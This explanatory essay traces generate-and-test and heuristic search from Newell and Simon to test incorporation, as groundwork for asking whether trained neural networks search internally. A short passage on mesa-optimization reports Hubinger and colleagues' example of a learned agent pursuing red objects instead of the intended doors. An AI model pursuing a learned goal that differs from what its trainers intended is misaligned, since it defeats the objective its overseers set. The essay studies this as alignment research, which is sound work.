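# Generate-and-Test and Heuristic Search as the Source of Definitions of Learned Search

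## What generate-and-test means

Generate-and-test is a problem-solving method in which one process produces possible answers and another checks them, until an answer passes. Many early artificial intelligence programs worked this way, and textbooks still present it as the simplest kind of search. When researchers ask whether a trained neural network "searches", they usually mean a similar process, in which something inside the network produces options, scores them and picks among them.

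Finding the forgotten code of a bicycle lock is a simple example of generate-and-test. The lock has three wheels, each with the digits 0 to 9. The owner sets the wheels to 000 and pulls, then tries 001, 002, and so on towards 999, stopping when the lock opens. Each three-digit number is a *candidate*, an item that the search might return. The *generator* is the process that produces candidates, here adding one to the last number. The *test* is the process that judges them, here the lock itself, which either opens or stays shut. There are 1,000 candidates, so the owner will open the lock within 1,000 pulls, and after about 500 on average if every code is equally likely.

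The owner can tell whether a code works but doesn't know the right one. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon based their account of problem solving in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, on this difference between having a test and having a generator that directly produces something that passes it. If the owner had such a generator, like a slip of paper with the code on it, there would be no need to search.

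How well the method works depends a good deal on the generator. Counting upwards reaches every code exactly once. Someone who spins the wheels at random and keeps no record will repeat some codes, will need 1,000 pulls on average, and can never be sure of finishing by any particular time. An owner who half remembers that all three digits were the same can do much better by starting with 000, 111, 222 and so on. Ten pulls are enough if the memory is right, but if it is wrong, the owner still has the other 990 codes to go through. A *heuristic* is a rule like this one, which usually reduces the search needed but does not guarantee success.

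The test can make an even bigger difference. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. That makes 100^10 combinations, and a burglar working blindly would try about half of them, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, with about fifty trials per dial and five hundred in all. The number of combinations is the same, but the burglar can now test part of a candidate instead of only the whole. Similar clicks on the bicycle lock would reduce the worst case from 1,000 codes to 30 wheel positions.

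### Search trees

A code with some wheels set and others open is a partial candidate, and computer scientists usually draw partial candidates as a tree. The point at the top represents the lock with no wheels set. Ten lines run down from it, one for each digit on the first wheel. Ten more run down from the end of each of those for the second wheel, and the same happens for the third. In the standard vocabulary, as given in Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, the points are *nodes* and the top one is the *root*. A line leads from a *parent* to a *child*, and a node without children is a *leaf*. The *branching factor* is the number of children a node has, and the *depth* of a leaf is the number of steps from the root down to it. The tree for the lock has branching factor 10 and depth 3, and its leaves are the complete codes.

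If every node has B children, each level has B times as many nodes as the one above it. There are B nodes one step below the root, B × B at the second level, and B^D leaves at depth D. This count is exact when all nodes branch equally and all paths are equally long, as on the lock, which has 10^3 = 1,000 leaves. In most real problems, some nodes branch more than others and some paths stop early, so B is an average and B^D is a rough estimate. Most of the tree's nodes are leaves. The lock's tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes, and about nine tenths of them are leaves.

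Because the depth is in the exponent, problems that look small quickly become impossible. Adding a fourth wheel to the lock multiplies the number of codes by ten, and a lock with ten wheels has ten billion codes. *Combinatoric Explosion*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas, uses chess as an example, with about 30 possible moves in each position. Looking ten plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) gives 30^10 positions at the bottom of the tree, nearly 10^15. A computer that examined one position every microsecond would need more than eighteen years to examine them all. A computer thirty times faster could search only one ply deeper in the same time.

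Nobody has to draw or store such a tree to search it. The owner of the lock works through one without thinking of it. According to Poole and Mackworth, a search algorithm needs only a way to produce the neighbours of a node and a way to tell whether a node is a goal. A system may therefore search a tree without containing anything that looks like one.

The tree saves work only when a test can reject partial candidates, because one rejection then removes every leaf below that node, which is called *pruning*. On a lock that gives no clicks, nothing can rule out a half-set lock, so the owner might as well think of a flat list of 1,000 codes. A chapter of the same textbook, *Solving CSPs by Searching*, shows this for constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs), in which the solver must give each variable a value without breaking any rules. One of its examples has three variables, A, B and C, each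 taking a value from 1 to 4, with the rules that A is smaller than B and B is smaller than C. Checking only complete assignments means checking 4^3 = 64 of them.

Now let the solver choose B first. If B is 1, all four values of A fail, and the solver never tries C. If B is 4, all four values of C fail, and the solver never tries A. If B is 2, four checks on A leave only A = 1, and the solver then tries all four values of C. If B is 3, four checks on C leave only C = 4, and the solver then tries all four values of A. In total, the solver makes 16 checks on partial assignments and 8 on complete ones, and finds the same four solutions. The saving is small with three variables, but fifteen variables with four values each have about a billion complete assignments, and at that size the saving determines whether anyone can solve the problem.

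The chapter uses "generate-and-test" only for the first of these procedures, which checks nothing until the assignment is complete. Newell and Simon used the phrase more broadly, for the basic cycle of many AI programs, including ones that built up a solution piece by piece. The broader sense is more useful for comparing algorithms because the narrow one excludes almost everything beyond the simplest case.

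### Five questions about any search

Counting up from 000, spinning the wheels at random and listening for clicks are all ways to search for a lock's combination. Five questions help distinguish them: what a candidate is, what generates it, what evaluates it, what the searcher remembers between steps, and what ends the search and is returned.

| | Counting up | Spinning at random | Listening for clicks |
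|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a complete code | a complete code | a code with some wheels still open |
| Generator | add one to the last code | spin all three wheels | turn the current wheel by one notch |
| Evaluation | pull the shackle | pull the shackle | listen for a click |
| Memory | the last code tried | nothing | the wheels already solved |
| End and result | the lock opens; the code | the lock opens; the code | the third wheel clicks; the code |

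As the row for memory shows, the owner who counts remembers a single number. Because the order is fixed, that number also records every code that has already failed, which is the only reason counting takes half as many pulls on average as spinning. Other algorithms remember much more, such as a list of all the partial candidates that still look worth extending, and some of them differ mainly in what they remember.

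How candidates are evaluated affects when the search can stop. The owner of the lock can stop as soon as a code opens it. When someone is looking for the cheapest route between two towns, however, the price of one route does not show whether a cheaper one remains. In problems like this, the test gives a score instead of a pass or a fail, and computer scientists often call it an *evaluation function*. The search stops when it has tried every candidate, when it can show that the remaining ones are all worse, or when it runs out of time and returns the best it has found. Even with a pass-or-fail test, a search can continue past the first solution. *Solving CSPs by Searching* gives one version of generate-and-test that returns the first solution and another that lists them all.

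### Neural networks and the question of learned search

So far a person has always chosen the procedure, and anyone can answer the five questions by reading the instructions, but a neural network has no such instructions.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative total with zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. The input numbers might encode a photograph, a chess position or a piece of text, and the output numbers might encode a label, a move or a guess at the next word. Running the network once from input to output is called a *forward pass*. The textbook chapter *Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs* describes it as calculating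 and storing the intermediate values in order, from the input layer to the output layer. The weights normally stay fixed during a forward pass.

The weights come from *training*. People choose a learning algorithm and an objective, which measures how well the network does, such as how often it labels photographs correctly. The algorithm runs the network on examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the result, shifts all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats this a very large number of times. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that training is therefore a search through the possible settings of the weights. People set up that search on purpose. The harder question is whether the trained network also runs a search of its own during its forward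 passes, one that nobody programmed.

The question is a real one because the people who train a network do not decide how it will do its task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, and that the result is a web of connections no human can easily decipher. Watching the network from outside does not settle the question either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations.

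Suppose two people each open a bicycle lock out of sight, one using a code written on a slip of paper and the other listening for clicks. An observer who sees only the open locks can't tell who used which method until each person is given a different lock. Similarly, a network that plays good chess might have stored suitable replies to many patterns, or it might work out where several moves lead and compare the results. It might also do some mixture of the two, which is one reason it has been hard to say whether a network searches. The two kinds of network could play alike in familiar positions but quite differently in unfamiliar ones.

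A learned search may also use a different test from the one intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the agent gets the same reward whether it learns to seek doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go expertly to the red objects. If the agent plans its route by searching, it contains a test of its own, and that test may be wrong even though the agent still searches well.

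This matters because there are signs that networks can do something like search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, builds its plans, and cites earlier evidence that strong chess networks look a few moves ahead. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reproduces in open language models a planning mechanism that other researchers had found in a proprietary one. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that ordinary training can give a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a procedure for searching a graph if the training examples are of the right kind.

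Whether any of these mechanisms counts as "search" depends on how the word is defined. This matters for AI safety because *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, is usually defined in terms of search.

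## Newell and Simon's theory of problem solving as search

Newell and Simon developed their account of search by writing programs and studying what the programs did, and stated it in general terms only later. Their first working program was the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw to find proofs in elementary logic. As Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *In Pursuit of Mind*, a survey of Newell's career, Newell had begun with chess, but the computers of 1955 had too little memory for it. The three looked for something simpler and chose logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Simon worked through the program by hand in December 1955, and it produced its first proof on a computer in August 1956.

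Newell, Shaw and Simon also meant the program as a psychological theory. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) argued that explaining how someone solves a problem means writing a program of simple, exactly defined steps that produces the same behaviour. Many people at the time thought problem solving was mysterious. A program that found proofs would show that such steps were enough to solve problems.

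### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

The program worked on expressions such as "p implies p", where p stands for any sentence. Every line of a proof is an axiom, a theorem already proved, or something that follows from earlier lines by the rules of logic. One rule allows replacing a variable with any other expression, as long as the same replacement is made everywhere the variable occurs. Another allows replacing a connecting word with its definition, so that "A implies B" becomes "not-A or B". By the rule of detachment, B follows from A and "A implies B". A fourth rule allows deriving "A implies C" from "A implies B" and "B implies C".

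Checking a finished proof against these rules is easy, but finding one is hard because the rules, like those of chess, allow an enormous number of steps and don't specify which to take. The Logic Theorist had four methods for choosing steps.

| Method | Target | Known theorem | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | any expression | one that turns into the target after swaps | nothing |
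| Detachment | B | A implies B | A |
| Forward chaining | A implies C | A implies B | B implies C |
| Backward chaining | A implies C | B implies C | A implies B |

Only substitution can finish a proof. The other three methods work backward from the goal, replacing it with a different expression whose proof would be enough to prove the goal. That expression is a *subproblem*, and the program can apply all four methods to it in turn.

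Newell and colleagues show the program at work on "p implies p". It tries substitution first and fails because it finds no similar theorem. It then tries detachment, which needs a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)". Replacing q with not-p in the known theorem "p implies (q or p)" gives "p implies (not-p or p)". Since "not-p or p" is by definition the same as "p implies p", this becomes "p implies (p implies p)", and the program now has to prove p. This is a dead end, since p could be any sentence, including a false one. Later the program tries forward chaining. It already has the theorem "p implies (p or p)", which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove. That is an axiom, so substitution completes the proof.

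Even a single substitution could involve a lot of trial and error. The crudest generator would make every possible substitution in every axiom, in a fixed order, and compare each result with the target. The Logic Theorist instead worked out the substitutions by comparing the axiom with the target. To turn "p implies (q or p)" into "r implies (r or r)", the first letter of each expression shows that p must become r, so the program never tried anything else for p.

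It also did not try substitution in most of its stored theorems. It described each expression by its number of levels, number of different variables and number of places for variables, then tried only the theorems whose description matched the target's, about a tenth of them in practice. Describing the axioms took about twenty seconds before the first problem and saved about a third of the computing time later.

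This similarity test was a heuristic and could go wrong. The expression "((p or q) or (p or q)) implies (p or q)" follows from the axiom "(p or p) implies p" by substituting "(p or q)" for "p", but it has more levels, variables and places than the axiom. A test that required all three counts to match would reject the one axiom that solves the problem.

The program kept its subproblems in a list. Each could give rise to more, so the list grew into a tree whose shape was not fixed in advance. If a subproblem came up again after failing, the program did not work on it again, and it could take simple subproblems before complicated ones. In the terms used for the bicycle lock, a candidate was a partial proof, running from the target back to an expression that still needed proving. Detachment and chaining generated the candidates, and substitution tested them by trying to complete the proof. The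 program stored the list and the theorems it had proved. It stopped when substitution succeeded or when it ran out of time or memory. Each test involved a second, smaller search, because the program had to look through its theorems for one that fit.

### The experiments of 1958

Newell and colleagues gave the program the axioms of *Principia* and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter, in the book's order. The program stored each theorem it proved for later use. It proved 38 of the 52, or 73 per cent. About half the proofs took less than a minute and most of the others took one to five minutes, on a machine that performed about 15,000 operations a second. A few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each extra step in the proof, perhaps exponentially, as one would expect when each step adds a level to the tree.

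They then erased the theorems the program had proved and asked it to prove a later one, Theorem 2.12, from the axioms alone. The program had proved this theorem in one step and about ten seconds in the first run, but this time it failed. When they restored just one earlier result, Theorem 2.03, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. The methods were the same each time, so the difference came entirely from what was in memory.

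Having more theorems sometimes slowed the program down. It took about 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems, because they led it into many dead ends, but only about 15 minutes when it had just the axioms and Theorem 2.16. A stored theorem can shorten a proof, but it also adds a branch to the search wherever it seems to apply.

To show how much the heuristics helped, Newell and colleagues compared the Logic Theorist with a procedure that tried all possibilities in order. They estimated that their main procedure of this kind would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. In their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell put the number of possibilities at 10 raised to a power in the hundreds or thousands. For its harder proofs, the program typically searched a tree of about 50 branches.

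These figures are good evidence that selective search beats blind enumeration. They are weaker evidence about other methods, since the comparison was with a single exhaustive procedure whose running time was estimated. Selectivity also meant that the program could fail to find a proof that existed, and it left 14 of the 52 theorems unproved.

The evidence that people solve problems the way the program does was weaker. Like a human student, the program did better when problems came in a helpful order, and a hint could help it solve a problem it had previously failed. But many quite different programs would also benefit from hints. In the 1971 article, Simon and Newell called the evidence slender and acknowledged important differences between the program's processes and those of people.

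### Means-ends analysis and the General Problem Solver

Some of these differences became clear when Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems. People were more goal-directed than the program. They compared what they had with what they wanted, noticed a difference, and looked for a step that would reduce it. This method is called *means-ends analysis*, and from 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon built a new program, the General Problem Solver, around it.

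The program first finds the most important difference between the current situation and the goal. It looks up this difference in a table that lists the *operators*, or possible actions, that reduce each kind of difference, and picks one. If the program can apply the operator, it does so and compares again. If not, it makes whatever is missing into a new goal and works on that in the same way.

Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with someone at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who wants to get to an office in Menlo Park, California. The following trace adds a few details to their example.

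| Current goal | Main difference | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| be in Menlo Park | over 2,000 miles | take a flight | not yet possible: no ticket, not at the airport |
| have a ticket | no ticket | buy one | done |
| be at the airport | several miles | take a taxi | not yet possible: still indoors |
| be at the kerb | a few yards | walk | done |

The traveller can now take the taxi and then the flight. After landing, the traveller is still some miles from the office, and the program deals with that difference in the same way.

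The comparison with the goal is a kind of test that gives not only a pass or a fail but also how the current state differs from the goal, and the program uses that difference to generate the next step. So the traveller does not have to consider every action possible in an office in Pittsburgh, most of which would not help in getting to California.

Some search remains, because several operators may reduce the same difference and the one chosen may not lead to a solution. The General Problem Solver mostly followed one line of subgoals downwards before returning to the alternatives. Newell was unhappy with how this worked in practice, because once a part of the program had started on a subgoal, it had no information about the wider situation and could keep pursuing a hopeless line.

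The program was called "General" because it separated the method of solving problems from the description of a particular task. In principle, a user could give it a new task by changing only the description. But the description had to include the table of differences and operators, which held much of the useful knowledge. In *The Problems with Problem Solving*, a critical history of the research, Ohlsson (2012) points out that someone had to build a new table for each kind of task. It is also unclear what the table would correspond to in a person facing an unfamiliar problem, who cannot have learned it from earlier attempts.

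People do not always work this way. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries. Ohlsson cites a 1974 study by James Greeno, who found that people solve it in short runs of forward moves and do not build up a stack of subgoals as the General Problem Solver did. Ohlsson concludes that the program failed as a general theory of how people think, but Anderson (1993) defends means-ends analysis as the main way people organise their problem solving. Greeno's result does not rule this out, since people could rely mainly on means-ends analysis and still use other methods. It does count against the original hope that a single mechanism underlies every human strategy.

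### The problem space

The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver both worked in what Newell and Simon, by 1972, called a *problem space*, a set of situations the program could represent together with operators that turned one situation into another. Ohlsson defines a problem space as a representation of the initial problem, a goal, and the actions that the problem solver will consider. A particular problem needs all three, although different goals can share the same situations and operators.

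A problem space can be far too large to write down. In the travel example, it includes every combination of where the traveller is, how much money they have and whether they have a ticket. As with the tree for the lock, nobody has to store the whole space, and Laird and Rosenbloom note that a search visits only a small part of it.

Simon and Newell distinguished the problem space, which is the task as the solver represents it, from the *task environment*, which is the task as an outside observer would define it. Two people given the same puzzle may therefore search different problem spaces. The task environment limits which problem spaces are possible, and the problem space limits which methods the solver can use.

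One of the puzzles Newell and Simon studied most closely shows how much the definition of a situation can matter. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each of the ten letters stands for a different digit, and the solver must find digits that make the sum correct, given only that D is 5. Suppose first that a situation is a complete assignment of digits to letters. The nine remaining letters can be matched to the nine remaining digits in 362,880 ways, and the solver can only try them one by one.

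Now suppose the solver also keeps track of carries and of whether a digit is odd or even. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. The next column adds L to itself plus the carried 1, so R is odd. In the left-hand column, 5 plus G, perhaps with a carry, gives R, so R is larger than 5 and, being odd, must be 7 or 9. In the column beside it, O plus E gives O again, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E must be 9, which leaves 7 for R, and the solver has found three letters without guessing.

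Both solvers have the same puzzle and test, but the second has a richer problem space, in which it can show that part of a candidate is wrong or forced before generating the rest. Real solvers fall somewhere in between. In one of Newell and Simon's records, a person who had worked out that T is 0 then considered R = 7 and took L to be 3. R is indeed 7, but L is 8, so anyone who takes this path eventually has to back up.

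Newell and Simon used such records to trace people's paths through a problem space, one remark at a time. The work was slow, and according to Ohlsson, their analysis of one 20-minute session with this puzzle fills 95 pages of the 1972 book.

### Problems as tests and generators

Newell and Simon stated the theory in its most general form in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They defined stating a problem as specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and solving it as using the generator to produce something that passes the test. They offered this as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, which asks how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Chess players, for example, can recognise checkmate, but no player or program has a generator that produces only winning moves.

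Parts of this idea were older. The psychologist Otto Selz had described a problem as a "schematic anticipation", in which the solver looks for an unknown that stands in a specified relation to something given. This is close to having a test but not yet a solution. Adriaan de Groot built on Selz's work to study how chess players think. In 1958, Newell and colleagues matched their program's processes to Selz's account point by point. Newell had also taken every course that the mathematician George Polya taught at Stanford. Polya's *How to Solve It* (1945) teaches rules of thumb for finding proofs and solutions. Marvin Minsky's 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* treated search as one of the main areas of the new field.

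Newell and Simon went beyond a definition of problem solving and proposed the *heuristic search hypothesis*, that a *physical symbol system* solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". A physical symbol system is a physical system that stores patterns standing for things and has processes for changing those patterns. Newell and Simon included both computers and people in this class.

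Newell and Simon presented their theory as an empirical generalisation and compared it with the germ theory of disease. Germ theory was valuable even though many diseases are not caused by germs, because doctors learned from it what kind of cause to look for. On this reading, one should expect to find search inside a system that solves problems.

### Why the search goes one step at a time

In the lecture, Newell and Simon also argued that problem solvers have to search selectively because, for real tasks, the available computing power is small compared with the size of the tree. This is a stronger limit than the fact that any physical system can carry out only a finite number of steps in a finite time. They set aside imaginary systems that could examine all the nodes at each level of the tree simultaneously, taking no longer on levels with more nodes.

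Newell and Simon concluded from this that a system with limited resources might as well be treated as *serial*, doing one thing at a time. If it can do only a little in any short period, it always has to decide what to do next, and its intelligence lies largely in making that decision well. Extra processors do not remove the need to choose, because they add little search depth in a tree that branches as much as the one for chess.

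In the 1971 article, Simon and Newell relied on evidence about people to show that the processing is literally serial, since the argument does not establish this. They described human short-term memory as holding only about seven symbols and estimated that storing a symbol in long-term memory takes five to ten seconds. Nobody in their experiments seemed to search several separate parts of a problem space at once. They also conceded that a parallel system, or one with much faster storage, might look for solutions in quite different ways. This concession matters for neural networks because each layer computes many numbers in parallel. Such a network still has limited resources, but it need not divide its work into the one-at-a-time choices Newell and Simon had in mind.

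In Newell and Simon's view, a hard problem is one that would take a great deal of search unless the solver applied enough intelligence to it. They rejected the idea that a more intelligent system searches more. A solver goes straight to the answer if it knows enough, and has to search only when its knowledge runs out. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches, while the strongest human players seldom explored more than a hundred.

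If solutions are scattered through a space at random, one system can outperform another only by luck. Intelligence can make a difference only where the space has some pattern, the solver can detect it, and the generator can respond to it. The burglar from the first section can use the clicks of a defective safe, but even a very clever burglar gets no information from a perfect one.

Newell and Simon argued that brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. IBM's Deep Blue disproved this in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with the help of a search far larger than any human could carry out. Their more general point still holds, that the size of a search tree is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting decision, because Kasparov played almost as well with a tiny fraction of the search.

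### What the theory leaves out

By the early 1990s, questions about problem solving no longer drove research on higher cognition. Ohlsson blames this partly on the method of studying individuals in detail. A study could show how one person had solved one puzzle, but the next person often did something quite different, and there was no obvious way to combine the results into general laws.

Ohlsson mainly criticizes the theory for being "seriously incomplete". It describes what happens once someone has a problem space and a strategy for searching it, but not how they get either. Ohlsson divides this gap into five questions: how people first perceive a problem, why some actions come to mind and not others, where goals come from, why people prefer certain first moves even in unfamiliar situations, and how they judge whether a step has helped.

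Deriving a test of progress from the goal is harder than it looks. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, two people have to row back together at one point in the solution. This looks like a step in the wrong direction if progress is measured by counting the people on the far bank, which seems the natural test. Even very able people can get stuck there for minutes because this test misleads them, although they have the right goal.

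Newell and Simon pointed out this gap themselves. In 1971 they wrote that their answer raised the new question of how people generate a problem space when they meet a new task, and in their 1972 book they called this part of the theory tentative and incomplete. Both later returned to the question, Simon in the UNDERSTAND project and Newell in Soar, a general problem-solving architecture. But Ohlsson found their discussions of it either brief or unconvincing, and still listed it as open forty years later.

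Another possible reply is that finding a problem space is itself a search. In an example from the Turing lecture, a chequerboard is missing two diagonally opposite corners, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take practically for ever. But the missing squares are the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Someone who thinks of the colours hardly has to search. Newell and Simon suggested that the search may have moved from the possible arrangements to the possible ways of representing the problem. This reply preserves the theory, but it doesn't explain what generates the representations or what test picks out a good one. Newell and Simon called the subject largely unexplored.

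Ohlsson wants to keep heuristic search and regards it as unavoidable. In an unfamiliar problem, some choices will be wrong, and a solver whose choice turns out badly can only try something else or give up. Anyone who succeeds must therefore act tentatively, evaluate the outcome and vary what they do, which Ohlsson takes to be the key components of heuristic search.

The argument is persuasive, but it makes the idea very broad. A cat shut in a box, clawing at one thing after another until the door opens, also acts tentatively, notices that it is still inside, and tries something else. Newell and Simon's theory was more specific. As Ohlsson explains elsewhere in the same article, they proposed that people do much of the search in their heads, imagining and comparing the results of actions before acting. Evidence that a system keeps trying until it succeeds does not show that it searches in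 this way.

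## Moving the test into the generator

Newell and Simon held that a solver has to search only where it lacks knowledge, but this does not explain how knowledge reduces search. One explanation is that a programmer can move some of the test's information about what a solution looks like into the generator. The generator then stops producing candidates that the test would have rejected.

### Newell's weak methods

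This idea goes back to Newell's 1969 chapter *Heuristic Programming: Ill-Structured Problems* (reprinted in NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics*, 1980), which tried to bring the methods of early artificial intelligence into one scheme. A method is *general* if it applies to many kinds of problem. It is *powerful* if it is likely to find a solution, finds good ones, or needs little time and memory. Newell argued that generality limits power, because a method can use any condition it requires a problem to meet, and a more general method requires fewer conditions.

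A *weak method* is one at the general end of this scale. It needs little information about the problem and guarantees little about the result. Newell called generate-and-test "the weak method par excellence". The chapter describes four others: hill climbing, heuristic search, matching an expression against a form with blanks in it, and induction, which looks for a rule that fits a set of examples. Matching shows how a little more information helps. The Logic Theorist used it to find substitutions, and the work grows with the length of the form, not with the number of expressions that fit it.

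Newell also used weak methods to explain why some problems seem ill structured. Choosing a site for a new warehouse is a well-structured problem for a firm that has a good procedure for it, but a vague one for a firm with only general methods. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) summarises Newell's view that ill-structured problems are those for which only weak methods are available. As the planning researcher Sacerdoti observed, weak methods are not enough in practice for problems of any real complexity, so it matters how they can turn into stronger ones.

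Newell expected to find a continuous line from weak methods to strong ones and tried to trace it for linear programming. In a typical problem, a factory must decide how much of each product to make to maximise profit within fixed limits on labour and materials. A crude hill climber changes the quantities by arbitrary amounts, then checks whether the new plan stays within the limits and raises profit. Suppose we also know that if a change raises profit, more of the same change raises it further. The solver can then go straight to the nearest limit, so it only needs to consider plans that lie on a limit.

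With more assumptions of this sort, the procedure begins to resemble the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex chooses among a finite set of plans and calculates in advance which change will raise profit. Every change it makes is allowed and is an improvement, so it does not need the hill climber's two checks. Newell worked out only two intermediate steps in this progression and warned that "a single ancestral lineage should not be expected".

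In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Bennett and Dietterich attribute to the chapter the bolder idea that all problem-solving methods are improvements on generate-and-test. They look for the operation that produces these improvements.

### An equation with nothing left to test

Newell and Simon had given a small example of such an operation in their Turing lecture, using equations of the form AX + B = CX + D. For 5x + 3 = 2x + 18, the simplest generator tries whole numbers in turn, and the test checks whether each one makes the two sides equal.

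| x | 5x + 3 | 2x + 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 23 | 26 |
| 5 | 28 | 28 |

The sixth candidate passes. A better generator rearranges the equation, subtracting 2x from both sides to get 3x + 3 = 18, subtracting 3 to get 3x = 15, and dividing by 3 to get x = 5. It uses two kinds of information. One is the rule that doing the same thing to both sides leaves the solution unchanged, which holds for every equation of this form. The other is the difference between the current equation and the form "x = a number", which changes at each step. The search tree has a branching factor of one, so the generator takes several steps but never has to backtrack. Because every step preserves the solution, the result doesn't need to be tested.

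Rearranging also works in cases where trial and error fails. If the 18 becomes 19, the answer is 16/3, and a solver that tries only whole numbers will search forever.

Bennett and Dietterich call this kind of change *test incorporation*. The programmer finds a part of the test that can be separated from the rest, finds a place for it in the generator, and changes the generator so that all its candidates satisfy that part. They hypothesized that a series of such changes can turn naive generate-and-test into any other method.

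Usually only part of the test can move into the generator. In *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, Dietterich and Bennett give the example of finding all pairs of full brothers in a family database. The naive generator produces every combination of four people (two possible brothers, a mother and a father), and the test checks their sexes and relationships. A database of 100 people gives 100^4, or 100 million, combinations. An improved generator starts with a male, looks up his parents, and then looks up the other children of one of them. If 50 of the people are male and no parent has more than four children, it produces at most 200 combinations. The test still has to check that the second child is a different person, is male and has the same other parent.

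A solver can also move parts of the test into the generator while it runs. Suppose someone has to guess a number from 1 to 100 and learns after each guess whether it was too high or too low. If 50 is too low, the guesser can rule out every number up to 50. Always guessing near the middle of the remaining numbers takes at most seven guesses. If the guesser learned only that a guess was wrong, as the owner of the bicycle lock does, each guess would rule out just one number.

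The owner can't do better because the inside of the lock is hidden. Test incorporation requires access to the parts of both the test and the generator. Bennett and Dietterich give the example of someone reading an electronic bulletin board through a program that shows every message in order. The reader knows which messages are relevant but can't change the program, and so must go through them one by one.

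### Finding one, finding all and finding the best

To make the hypothesis precise, Bennett and Dietterich had to define the naive starting point. They required one generator and one test. The generator could only produce possible complete solutions, and the test could only recognise solutions. Without these limits, the starting point might already have contained the methods they wanted to derive.

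Opening a safe meets these requirements. It is a "find one" problem because any combination that works will do, and each combination can be tested by itself.

In a "find all" problem, each candidate must be a whole set of answers. For the equation x² = 9, the set {3, 4} fails because 4 is not a solution, and {3} fails because it is incomplete. Only {3, −3} passes. This is a very inefficient way to find two numbers, but it keeps the generator and the test separate.

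"Find best" problems are harder to divide into a generator and a test. With routes between two towns, for example, knowing how good one route is does not show whether it is the best. The test would have to produce the other routes itself to find out, which would make the generator unnecessary. Bennett and Dietterich addressed this by having the generator produce a pair: a proposed best item and a set that is supposed to contain all the possible items. The test checks that the set is correct and complete and that the proposed item is the best in it. They admit that this breaks one of their own requirements, because the candidate now includes more than a possible answer.

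They could derive the usual procedure, which keeps only the best item so far, from this clumsy one. Given routes that cost 40, 55 and 30, it stores 40, rejects 55 and replaces 40 with 30. It also needs no separate check for completeness if the generator signals when it has run out of items.

Keeping the best item so far works only if the solver can compare two items without knowing the rest. The solver cannot do this in one of Bennett and Dietterich's examples, which is to find the point in a set nearest to the set's centre of mass. For the points 1, 2 and 9 on a line, the centre is 4 and the nearest point is 2. Adding a point at 20 moves the centre to 8 and makes 9 the nearest point. A solver that had discarded 9 after comparing it with 2 would get the wrong answer.

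A neural network that scored several options and picked the highest-scoring one would be working on a "find best" problem. A separate test might well produce each score, but whether the chosen option was the best available would still depend on which options the generator had produced.

### Deriving heuristic search

Most search programs build candidates a piece at a time. To derive heuristic search, Bennett and Dietterich therefore assumed that the generator works by extending paths. The generator keeps a store of partial paths, picks one of them, picks a possible next step, and checks whether that step can follow that path. If so, it adds the step and puts the longer path back in the store. When a path is complete, the generator also passes it to the test.

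Dietterich and Bennett use the example of planning a trip from Palo Alto, California, to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Suppose a plan has four steps and there are 20 actions to choose from at each step. That gives 20^4 = 160,000 sequences, most of them absurd, such as boarding a plane before leaving the house. The first incorporation moves the check on each step into the generator, so that it produces only actions that are possible at that point. If three actions are possible at each step, 3^4 = 81 plans remain.

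Other parts of the test can be moved into the generator as preferences about which path to extend and which step to add. A generator that prefers steps that reduce the difference from the goal carries out means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver. The goal was originally part of the test, which rejected plans that ended anywhere else, but now it helps the generator choose steps. A generator that always extends the newest path carries out depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another. Bennett and Dietterich count this as a derivation too, although it is less convincing because a path's age is unrelated to what makes a solution good.

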